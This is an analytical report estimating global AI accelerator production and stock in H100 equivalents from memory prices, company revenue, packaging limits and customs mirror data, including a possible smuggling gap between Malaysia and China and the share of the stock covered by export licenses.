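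The change expected for 2027 is much larger. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives average prices of $1.67 per gigabit ($13.36 per GB) for 2026 and $3.70 per gigabit ($29.60 per GB) for 2027. With a packaging yield of 90%, $30 billion of HBM would supply 7.0 million B300s at the 2026 price but only 3.2 million at the 2027 price. An analyst who kept using the 2026 price would mistake the price increase for a more than twofold rise in accelerator production.

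TrendForce's own average for 2026 has also changed. In October, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) reported it as $1.74 per gigabit, 4% above the November figure. The article also said that SK Hynix was renegotiating prices with some customers.

An average price also hides differences between buyers. According to *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026), the investment bank Cantor heard from industry contacts that SK Hynix had set prices for HBM4, the newest generation, at $32 per GB for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD. If that is right, $1 billion buys Nvidia 31 million GB and AMD 25 million. TrendForce expects Google, whose TPUs Broadcom helps make, to increase its share of HBM demand from 22% to 31% in 2027. That shift would affect the average price even if each buyer's price stayed the same.

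The amount of memory per chip is changing too. TrendForce expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, to have 384 GB. But the shortage led Nvidia to consider smaller or older memory, and it had not settled on a design when TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) appeared in August. One option was stacks with eight layers of DRAM instead of 12. Cantor's contacts said Nvidia wanted to keep shipping about 15 million GPUs but could not get enough memory for the larger stacks.

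With the same DRAM dies, an eight-layer Rubin Ultra would have 256 GB. Before packaging losses, 1 billion GB would supply 3.9 million of those chips, compared with 2.6 million of the original design. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that eight-layer memory costs about 10% to 20% more per GB. Suppliers' revenue would therefore rise by only 10% to 20% while the number of chips rose by 50%, so the change would be hard to detect from revenue.

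Stockpiles would cause errors even with better price data, so an analyst has to adjust each year's shipments for the memory buyers held at the start and end of the year. In January 2026, Nvidia held an estimated $1.4 billion of unused HBM, enough for about 300,000 B300s. Those chips would count toward 2026 production even though Nvidia had bought the memory earlier. Nvidia's purchase commitments don't show how much memory was delivered in a given year. They reached $390 billion at the end of October 2026, mostly because of memory contracts that run for several years.

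Counting stacks would avoid the price problem, but stacks in recent accelerators range from 16 GB to 36 GB, so gigabytes are a better unit. One way to estimate total gigabytes is from factory capacity. TrendForce expects Samsung and SK Hynix together to increase the number of DRAM wafers they can prepare for stacking from 380,000 to 540,000 a month by the end of 2027, a rise of 42%. It expects CoWoS-type packaging capacity to grow by 83% over the same period, so memory will probably remain the tighter limit. Estimating total gigabytes from these wafer figures would still require the number of dies per wafer, the share of stacks that work and a capacity figure for Micron.

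## From yearly production to the world stock of accelerators

Supplies of wafers, packaging and memory limit how many accelerators companies could have made in a year. An analyst can estimate more directly how many they sold by dividing the chip revenue in their accounts by the average price of a chip. Adding up several years of sales gives most of the world stock.

### Dividing revenue by price

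Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales of each product like this:

chips = compute revenue × hardware share × product's share ÷ average price

Nvidia splits its data center revenue into compute and networking. Compute includes a little software and cloud revenue, so Epoch AI treats 95% to 99% of it as hardware. Nvidia seldom reports revenue by chip model, but its comments to investors are detailed enough to divide most quarters' revenue among the models.

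In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97% of that was hardware, the chips and servers brought in $99.2 billion. Blackwell accounted for about $11 billion, and the H20, the weaker model for China, for about 13% of the total. The rest came from the Hopper-generation H100 and H200.

| Product | Revenue | Price range | Chips, central (range) | H100e |
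|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $25,000 to $32,000 | 2.67 million (2.35 to 3.01) | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $10,000 to $15,000 | 1.06 million (0.86 to 1.29) | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $33,000 to $42,000 | 0.30 million (0.26 to 0.33) | 0.75 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.0 million | 3.6 million |

The H20 result is close to an analysts' estimate, reported by Reuters, of about 1 million H20s in 2024. But Epoch AI used that report when it chose its H20 price, so the match is not independent evidence.

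Price is the weakest input, partly because some customers buy GPUs and others buy complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server costs about 38% more than its GPUs alone. If Nvidia sells more complete servers than an analyst assumes, the same revenue represents fewer chips. According to a 2023 article, Nvidia's own servers made up only about 20% of its data center revenue, so Epoch AI widened its price ranges instead of modeling servers separately.

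### Testing the method against Nvidia's count

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell GPUs the company had shipped through October 2025, excluding China. The figures below count each Blackwell package once.

| Generation | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
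| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The combined count is very close only because the two errors offset each other. They offset less in H100e, since each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the model is about 0.9 million H100e, or 7%, too low.

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference but not the Blackwell one. Huang's original figure was 6 million Blackwell dies, and the model's 2.54 million packages contain only 5.1 million. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, or set Blackwell prices too high. The first error alone would be too small. The 300,000 extra Hoppers, at $28,000 each, account for $8.4 billion, which would buy only about 215,000 Blackwells at the model's average price of $39,200. Moving that revenue and also cutting the Blackwell price to $36,000 would close the gap.

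Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to the same disclosure, which weakens the Hopper comparison as a test. Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that revenue at $126 billion, which would mean about 5 million chips at $25,000 each.

Nvidia's count of Blackwell chips for the whole period is 18% above Epoch AI's total. For a typical quarter, Epoch AI's 95th percentile for a single Blackwell chip model is about 17% above its median. If the quarterly errors were independent, they would partly cancel when the quarters were added up, and an 18% miss would be very unlikely. The errors probably have a common cause, such as an assumed price that is too high in every quarter.

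An estimate for a single Nvidia product could therefore easily be off by 15% to 20%, even over a year or more. The B300 figure could be off by more, because Huang didn't say how many of the Blackwells were B300s.

### Companies that disclose less

The other designers require different methods:

| Designer | Starting point | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Broadcom's revenue from custom chips | The price of each TPU |
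| AMD | Accelerator revenue, disclosed for 2024 and inferred for 2025 | The split between accelerators and server processors |
| Amazon | Its own count of Trainium2 chips | Older and newer models |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of units | Large disagreements between analysts |
| Cambricon | Units sold, from its annual report | Computing power per chip |

Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Around 65% of it came from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $12 billion of that. To get a price, it estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

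price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, and that range alone changes the estimated number of TPUs by more than 40%. Epoch AI puts the price of the TPU v7 at $12,000, while outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

AMD disclosed that its Instinct accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in revenue in 2024. It doesn't regularly report accelerator revenue separately from server processor revenue, so Epoch AI estimates that accelerators made up 40% to 53% of AMD's $4.34 billion in data center revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

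Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 Ascend chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses 800,000, or roughly 530,000 H100e. It suspects that the Commerce Department's figure includes only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

The method greatly overestimated Amazon's chips. In February 2026, Amazon reported that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed," well below the 2 to 3 million that You et al. had estimated a month earlier. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon received about 1.1 million of the chips in 2025, not 2 million. It has also lowered its estimate for the Indiana and Mississippi campuses at the end of 2025 to about 1 million chips. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and Epoch AI thinks this ambiguity might shift the total by about 10%.

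Cambricon, a Chinese designer, is the only one of the six to publish annual unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. About 7,200 were small chips for devices, and the other 110,000 were accelerators that together amount to only about 29,000 H100e.

### From sales to stock

The stock at the end of each quarter is:

stock(t) = stock(t−1) + deliveries − retirements and failures

By the end of September 2025, designers had sold accelerators equivalent to about 16 million H100s (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Voronoi's graphic *Ranked* shows shipments of about 4.5 million H100e in the next quarter. Assuming no chips were retired, these figures put the stock at the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e.

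Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total. Of the roughly 20 million accelerators in its sales data, 3.2 million are from 2022 and 2023, and these add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the stock would be 8% smaller in H100e and about 16% smaller in number of chips. Failures among newer chips would reduce the stock further.

The stock happens to be about 20 million in both chips and H100 equivalents (H100e), because many chips weaker than an H100, such as H20s and older TPUs, offset the stronger Blackwells. The two totals should diverge as stronger chips replace weaker ones.

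Some chips that have been sold are not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware. It later reduced this to weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale when a server maker buys the chips, well before a data center receives them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after their sale, or 12 million if they take two quarters.

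License records cover chips still in crates as well as those in use, so a comparison with them needs the larger figure, which does not allow for this delay. The smaller figure is the right one for estimating how much AI training is possible this month.

### Chips built but not sold

A revenue-based count also misses finished chips that the designer still owns. US restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with H20s it could no longer sell to China, so it wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Companies value inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divided the write-down by the H20's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Press reports gave the same range.

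Chips that a company has written down can still be sold. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X, an accelerator for China, then reversed $360 million of that after it received licenses and sold some of the chips. Treating the written-down chips as scrap would have made the estimate of the stock too small, and adding them at both the write-down and the sale would have counted them twice.

Nvidia's unsold H200s were a larger omission. Reuters reported that the company had about 700,000 in inventory at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese buyers. In H100e, they amount to about seven times the written-down H20s. TSMC packaged them in 2025, but Nvidia records revenue from them only when it sells them. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources placed in Hong Kong in November 2026 could include many of the same chips, and counting those as 2026 production would date them a year late.

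Nvidia also had unsold Blackwells. It reported $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026. GPUs probably made up about three-quarters of that, or $6.6 billion. The H200s account for $2.4 billion at Epoch AI's figure for production cost, $3,480 each. If the other $4.2 billion was Blackwells that cost about $7,500 each to make, Nvidia had roughly 560,000 of them, or 1.4 million H100e. The number of Blackwells would be smaller if the inventory included complete servers.

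Together, the H20s, H200s and Blackwells add about 2.2 million H100e, so the stock of chips that existed was roughly a tenth larger than the stock sold.

### Why 15 million became 20 million

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The piece appeared on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By May, the estimated total for the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e.

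Most of the increase came from sales that companies had not yet reported in January. The version of Epoch AI's sales table from January 28 adds up to 16.5 million H100e through September 2025 and 18.1 million with part of the fourth quarter. Nvidia's figures stopped on October 26, Google's stopped on November 2, and AMD's did not include the fourth quarter at all. Later data and the Amazon correction account for the rest:

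| Change | H100e |
|---|---|
| January 28 table | 18.1 million |
| Rest of Nvidia's fourth quarter | +2.2 million |
| Rest of Google's fourth quarter | +0.7 million |
| AMD's fourth quarter | +0.2 million |
| Fewer Trainium2 chips | −0.7 million |
| Total | 20.5 million |

The difference between the two published totals therefore doesn't show that the stock grew by a third between January and May. A total can also change because an error is corrected. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its separate data on chip owners, which had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice and inflated the total by about 1 million H100e.

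### Growth in 2026

The stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In January it had reported 3.3-fold growth per year and a doubling time of seven months, but that figure covered growth since 2022, including a surge of about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

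If quarterly additions kept growing 2.5-fold per year from 4.5 million H100e, designers sold about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, and the stock reached about 42 million by the end of September. Epoch AI, which updated its sales data on November 24, also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the 16 million of September 2025 to about 42 million too. Both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement shows only that its figures are consistent.

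If the extrapolation is about right, more than half of the world's computing capacity is less than a year old. A licensed share that included 2026 licenses but used the end-2025 stock would be badly out of date.

### Comparing sales with factory limits

Epoch AI's sales data, with the Amazon correction and the rest of the fourth quarter added, implies that the four largest US designers sold about 8.9 million accelerators in 2025. Adding the unsold H200s and Blackwells, and the H20s that Nvidia finished that year, gives about 10.7 million. This total only approximates 2025 production, because some chips sold early in the year were made in 2024.

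| Measure for 2025 | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Limit from 5 nm wafers, if all became B200s | 32 million |
| Limit from packaging | 13.3 million |
| Limit from packaging and memory together | 12.2 million |
| Sales plus unsold chips | 10.7 million |
| Sales | 8.9 million |

The estimate is 12% below the tightest limit, so if the supply figures are right, it could be missing at most about 1.5 million chips that TSMC packaged. But an estimate can be too high and still fall below the limits, which is why comparing the estimate with them didn't reveal the 900,000 extra Trainium2s.

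High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stricter test for Nvidia, which used 69% of the world's supply by value. Raising Nvidia's use by 15% would push the four designers' combined share slightly above 100%, but a smaller error could go unnoticed. For example, the 460,000 Blackwells missing from Epoch AI's model would have needed about $1.7 billion of HBM, which fits within the $3.5 billion that Epoch AI's figures leave without an identified user.

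Only the supply figures are a separate check, because Epoch AI's shares of component supply start from its own sales estimates.

| Evidence | Origin | Independent of the sales estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer supply | TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices | Yes |
| Packaging capacity | Analysts and supply-chain reports | Yes, as far as outsiders can tell |
| HBM market | Memory makers' accounts and estimated market shares | Yes |
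| Four designers' shares of supply | Sales estimates divided by supply | No |
| Nvidia's Blackwell count | Nvidia | Yes |
| Nvidia's Hopper count | Nvidia | Partly, since Epoch AI adjusted its prices to it |

Even the limits of 13.3 million and 12.2 million are only partly independent, because they assume a mix of large and small packages taken from Epoch AI's component data. Without that assumption, the packaging limit could be anywhere from 9.3 million to 18.1 million chips. The supply figures are therefore good evidence that the sales count is the right order of magnitude, but not a reliable way to detect an error of a million chips.

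### What the total leaves out

Epoch AI believes that the designers it doesn't track have less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own accelerators, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips. Intel planned to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3s in 2025, though Epoch AI doubts that it did. Epoch AI also doesn't track startups such as Cerebras and Groq. The number of untracked designers is growing. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip.

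Epoch AI's data also omits some Chinese designers. ChinaTalk attributed a million accelerators to Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon, but Epoch AI's data includes only Cambricon's, about 135,000. If the other 865,000 are about as powerful as Cambricon's, at 0.26 H100e each, they would add 225,000 H100e, or about 1% of the end-2025 stock, and increase the number of chips by about 4%.

The data starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the other designers, so it omits older accelerators. It also omits gaming GPUs, professional graphics cards and chips for cars, some of which can run small AI models. Epoch AI sets sales of Nvidia's L40, a weaker data center GPU, to zero but leaves L40 revenue in the total, so its model counts that revenue as H100 sales. An analyst had forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, which would overstate the number of H100s by 65,000 to 98,000.

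Smuggled Nvidia chips are not missing from the total, because Nvidia sold them to someone before they were diverted.

The largest adjustments to the end-2025 stock are:

| Adjustment | H100e |
|---|---|
| Sales by tracked designers | About 20 million |
| Nvidia's disclosed counts in place of the model's | +0.9 million |
| Finished chips that Nvidia had not sold | +2.2 million |
| Untracked designers | Up to +2 million |
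| Retirement of all chips sold before 2024 | Up to −1.6 million |

The stock would be about 25 million H100e with all the increases and about 18 million with only the retirements. Errors in the other designers' sales could widen that range, but the known adjustments would mostly raise the total, so dividing licensed exports by 20 million would probably overstate the licensed share.

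## Tracing shipments through customs data

Company accounts give a world total but rarely the country where the chips ended up, because Nvidia often sells to a server maker or distributor that ships them on. Customs offices record the movement of the goods themselves. Each declaration names the companies, describes the goods, and gives a product code, a value, a weight or number of units, the country of origin, and the country the goods came from or are going to. Most governments publish only monthly totals for each code and country.

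Nearly all countries classify traded goods with the same six-digit codes from the Harmonized System (HS), and many add digits of their own. No six-digit code covers only accelerators.

| HS code | AI hardware it can cover | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (computer processing units) | AI servers | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 (other computer units) | Accelerator boards, some servers | Gaming graphics cards |
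| 8473.30 (computer parts) | Boards and modules | PC motherboards and cases |
| 8542.31 (processors and controllers) | Accelerators not yet on a board | Chips for phones and cars |

The Federal Reserve adds up the first three codes in its February 2026 note, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. It warns that the sum could be too high, because the codes also cover other products, or too low, because some AI hardware falls under other codes. The processor code, 8542.31, is broader still. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade data platform OEC, puts world imports under that code at $304 billion in 2023, about three times Nvidia's entire compute revenue for fiscal 2025. Analysts also disagree on which codes cover servers. OEC uses 8471.80 and leaves out 8471.50.

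The longer national codes help somewhat. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes and found that AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of these goods had grown 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other goods. But Waugh's category covers everything used to build and run AI infrastructure, which is much more than accelerators.

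For a single shipment, the written description can be better evidence than the customs code. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted diverted chips only where they were named in documents or trade data. The count covers six months of government records, and C4ADS says it is almost certainly too low.

### From shipments to national shares

Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer in October 2026 to estimate how much of the world's AI computing power each country has acquired. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. The method depends on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Almost every accelerator in a data center outside China therefore began as a Taiwanese export.

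Turning exports into national shares takes some bookkeeping, which an invented example can show. Suppose Taiwan exports accelerators with 100 units of computing power.

1. Taiwan sends 50 units directly to the United States, 25 to server factories in Mexico and 25 to other countries.
2. Mexico sends 24 of its 25 units on to the United States in finished servers.
3. US companies re-export 2 units to Europe.
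4. Chinese factories make another 5 units that never cross a border.

The United States ends up with 50 + 24 − 2 = 72 units out of 105, or 69%. Adding up every country's imports gives 126 units, of which the United States took 74, or 59%. That total counts chips twice when they pass through Mexico or the United States on their way elsewhere, and it leaves out Chinese production.

US imports from Taiwan and Mexico can stand in for US deployment because the chips are packaged in Taiwan and can reach a US data center only as imports, either directly or inside servers from a third country. Waugh finds that Taiwan and Mexico together account for about half of all US trade in AI-related products. Taiwan has since overtaken mainland China in total goods supplied to the United States, and Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026) attributes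 this to AI hardware.

Mexico is also a major destination for US exports of these goods, so an analyst has to subtract exports to Mexico before adding imports from it. The analyst also has to subtract H200s that stop in the United States on their way to China. The tariff applies to covered chips intended for customers outside the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), so it could help identify these H200s.

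Epoch AI's shares since 2022, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, come from this explorer. China's share includes the chips it makes itself. It is about 18% if every chip counts equally, so the average chip in China is only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. For the first half of 2026 alone, the US share is 78%.

At the growth rate in Epoch AI's sales data, the stock would have grown from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 33 million by mid-2026. If so, a US share of 72% overall and 78% of the new chips implies a share of about 68% of the chips from before 2026. Epoch AI had previously estimated the US share at the end of 2025 to be about 75%.

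The two numbers may measure different things. An American company's data center in Johor counts toward the US share if chips are counted by owner, but toward Malaysia's if they are counted by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a separate dataset that assigns chips to the companies that own them, wherever the data centers are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of its findings, reports that five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

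### Why the Federal Reserve's figures look so different

The United States has a much smaller share in the Federal Reserve's import data. The percentages in the three Federal Reserve rows below come from dividing its published figures. China's share of imports includes Hong Kong.

| Measure | Period | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, computing power | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% |
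| Federal Reserve, import value | January 2022 to July 2025 | 33% | 24% |
| Federal Reserve, import value | July 2025 | 49% | 19% |
| Federal Reserve, known AI supercomputers | July 2025 | 69% | 18% |

Ordinary computers and parts account for much of the difference. World imports under the three codes averaged $21 billion a month in 2023, when AI hardware was a smaller part of the trade. Subtracting each country's 2023 monthly average from its July 2025 imports crudely removes the ordinary goods, and raises the US share to 62% and lowers China's to 16%.

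July was a favorable month for that correction. Over the first seven months of 2025, the same subtraction gives the United States 49% and China 26%. Chinese imports jumped from $8.8 billion in February to $18.7 billion in March, weeks before the United States began requiring a license for the H20. If buyers were stocking up on H20s, import values would exaggerate China's share of computing power, because at the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, a dollar spent on H20s buys about a third as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s.

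The supercomputer row is a better check on Epoch AI's customs estimate because it comes from identified installations rather than trade data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also used identified installations and found similar shares, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. But the known installations make up only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese ones are harder to find.

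### Two records of one shipment

A legal shipment should leave two records, an export in one country's statistics and an import in the other's. These records, which economists call mirror data, seldom match exactly. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January. The two customs offices can also classify the same goods under different codes.

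The Federal Reserve's figures for trade between Taiwan and the United States show how much the choice of code matters. These are the totals for January to July 2025:

| HS code | Exports recorded by Taiwan | Imports recorded by the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $19.1 billion | $27.6 billion |
| 8471.80 | $32.7 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 8473.30 | $9.6 billion | $23.0 billion |
| All three | $61.5 billion | $59.4 billion |

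The totals are within 4% of each other, but an analyst who checked only HS code 8471.80 would conclude that $24 billion of goods had gone missing between Taiwan and the United States.

Classification can also shift from month to month. US imports from Taiwan under 8471.50 nearly tripled between April and May 2025, while the total for the three codes rose by only 22%. An estimate of US deployment based on that code alone would have shown a surge that partly reflected relabeling or a switch from boards to finished servers.

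Even the totals don't always match. For 2024, Taiwan recorded $54.5 billion of exports to the United States, but the United States recorded only $47.6 billion of imports from Taiwan. Some of that gap could come from goods billed to one country and shipped to another. If a US company buys boards from a Taiwanese factory and has them delivered to Mexico, the exporter may list the United States as the destination.

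### The $3.2 billion gap between Malaysia and China

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), Isabel Juniewicz, a researcher at Epoch AI, applied the mirror method to a more suspicious route. Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Freight and insurance can't explain the $3.2 billion gap, since even a 10% markup would account for less than $0.4 billion.

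In dollars, this gap is less than half the one in the 2024 trade between Taiwan and the United States. But China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's, whereas the largest mismatch for a single code in the table above is 3.7 to one.

A sale through a third place could produce the gap without any smuggling. Countries usually record imports by origin and exports by next destination. If a factory in Johor, Malaysia, sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia.

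Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has been assembling server racks in Johor since 2023, and Super Micro's new plant there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, TrendForce reported. At that rate, and at an assumed $100,000 per rack, the Super Micro plant could make $3.2 billion worth in less than seven months. The servers might also contain no accelerators, or only H20s, which China could buy without a license until April 2025.

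The argument for smuggling starts from the fact that China reports importing more servers from Malaysia than Malaysia reports exporting to China. A smuggler has a reason to deceive Malaysian officials, who are under US pressure to stop diversion. Chinese customs doesn't enforce US export rules, so the importer can describe the same servers accurately when they arrive.

Malaysian officials have caught shipments with this kind of false label. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The paperwork listed the servers as "computer components" and Malaysia as a transit point (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October they stopped another 30 servers, which the exporter had declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*,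 2026). Officials wouldn't name the destination (Popular AI, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*, 2026), so it isn't certain that those servers were going to China.

Both seizures came after the two years Juniewicz studied. Malaysia had begun requiring permits for exports of US AI chips on July 14, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). For the first 18 months of the study period, exporters had no such permit to evade, although a false label could still hide a violation of US rules. A gap that widened sharply after July 2025 would support the smuggling explanation.

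An analyst could also look for the missing $3.2 billion elsewhere in Malaysia's records:

| What happened | What the analyst would find | Smuggling? |
|---|---|---|
| The servers went through Hong Kong or Singapore | Extra exports to those places | Possibly |
| The two countries used different codes | Extra exports to China under other codes, at normal prices | No |
| The exporter labeled servers as parts | Extra exports of "parts" at tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each | Probably |
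| The servers only changed planes in Malaysia | Transit papers but perhaps no export entry | Possibly |
| The exporter declared nothing, or a false low value | Little or no trace | Yes |

Without those checks, the gap justifies an investigation but doesn't reliably show how many chips were smuggled. Re-routing and smuggling can also overlap. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with misleading Dell and Super Micro about the final users of servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia (Taipei Times, 2025). The customs entry for each leg of such a journey can be accurate even if the buyer misstated who would use the servers.

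If the whole gap did consist of smuggled AI servers, the number of chips would depend on the price per server. Servers were worth about $400,000 each in the October seizure and about $180,000 each in the June seizure, at 1.28 Singapore dollars to the US dollar. With eight accelerators per server, $3.2 billion would buy between 63,000 and 141,000 accelerators. If they were H100s or H200s, that would be roughly a tenth to a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025.

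Malaysia imported enough chips to supply that trade. Taiwan's records show that Malaysia bought $4.9 billion of GPUs in 2024 and another $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The gap equals 28% of those purchases, and would be a smaller share if the rest of 2025 were included.

The surge in imports also has innocent explanations. Technology companies were building data centers in Malaysia, and Tom's Hardware noted that buyers were hurrying to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in May 2025. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Tom's Hardware put Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $1.87 billion, while TrendForce gave $2.40 billion for the same month and category, although both cited the same Taiwanese agency.

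### Prices, and what happens after import

Customs values are more useful for estimating national shares than for counting chips, because converting dollars into chips requires the same uncertain prices as a count based on revenue. At $37,500 each, the middle of Epoch AI's range for Blackwell chips, $1 billion of imports represents about 27,000 chips. If the chips arrive in complete servers that cost 38% more per chip, the same $1 billion represents about 19,000.

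For a share, the price cancels out if every country pays the same amount for the same mix of chips:

(country's imports ÷ price) ÷ (world imports ÷ price) = country's imports ÷ world imports

An analyst can then multiply the share by a world total from sales data. China is the main exception because export controls have given it a different mix.

Customs offices don't update an entry when the chips later move. If a company legally imports accelerators into Malaysia and someone smuggles them out a year later, the chips remain in Malaysia's total unless the analyst corrects for it. Smuggling hardly affects the US share, because Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is only about 3% of the end-2025 stock. But those chips would be roughly a third of China's computing power, so China's share depends heavily on whether the estimate includes them.

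Chinese companies can rent chips abroad and use them remotely, without the chips entering China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS, and rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely from abroad probably make up almost half of the computing power available to China.

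## Calculating the share of the stock that license records cover

Sales estimates and customs data are enough to put limits on the licensed share:

licensed share = licensed chips delivered ÷ world stock

Both quantities have to be in H100-equivalents (H100e) and refer to the same date. Most of the known licensed deliveries came in Nvidia's quarter ending October 25, 2026, so this calculation uses that date. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the stock was about 42 million H100e at the end of September, and another 25 days of sales bring it to about 45 million.

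The shares below are original arithmetic. They use figures from the named sources, none of which published the shares themselves.

### A ceiling from where the chips are

An upper limit on the share that license records cover can be calculated without license data. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States. If those chips were never exported under license, licensed exports can be at most 28% of the stock, or 12.6 million H100e.

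The assumption could fail for servers built in Vietnam. A factory there may need a license to receive accelerators, even if it then ships the finished servers to Texas. Those chips would be in both BIS's files and the US total.

The 72% could be slightly too high if the customs estimate counted as American any H200s that only passed through the United States on their way to China. Sales figures and press reports suggest that at most about 700,000 H200s had reached Hong Kong and the mainland by early November, so the error should be no more than about 1.5 percentage points.

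Some of the chips in the other 28% can't have a license record either. The table gives a range for each group.

| Chips with no license record | Smallest, million H100e | Largest, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese designers | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Sold to China before a license requirement applied | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Exported to other countries without a license | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 10.4 |

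For Chinese designers, the low estimate counts only Huawei's 2025 output. The high estimate adds 0.3 million H100e for other Chinese companies and 1.0 million for Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The 1.0 million is 4% of the roughly 25 million H100e sold in 2026 by late October, and it is a high estimate because it assumes Nvidia supplied all of them.

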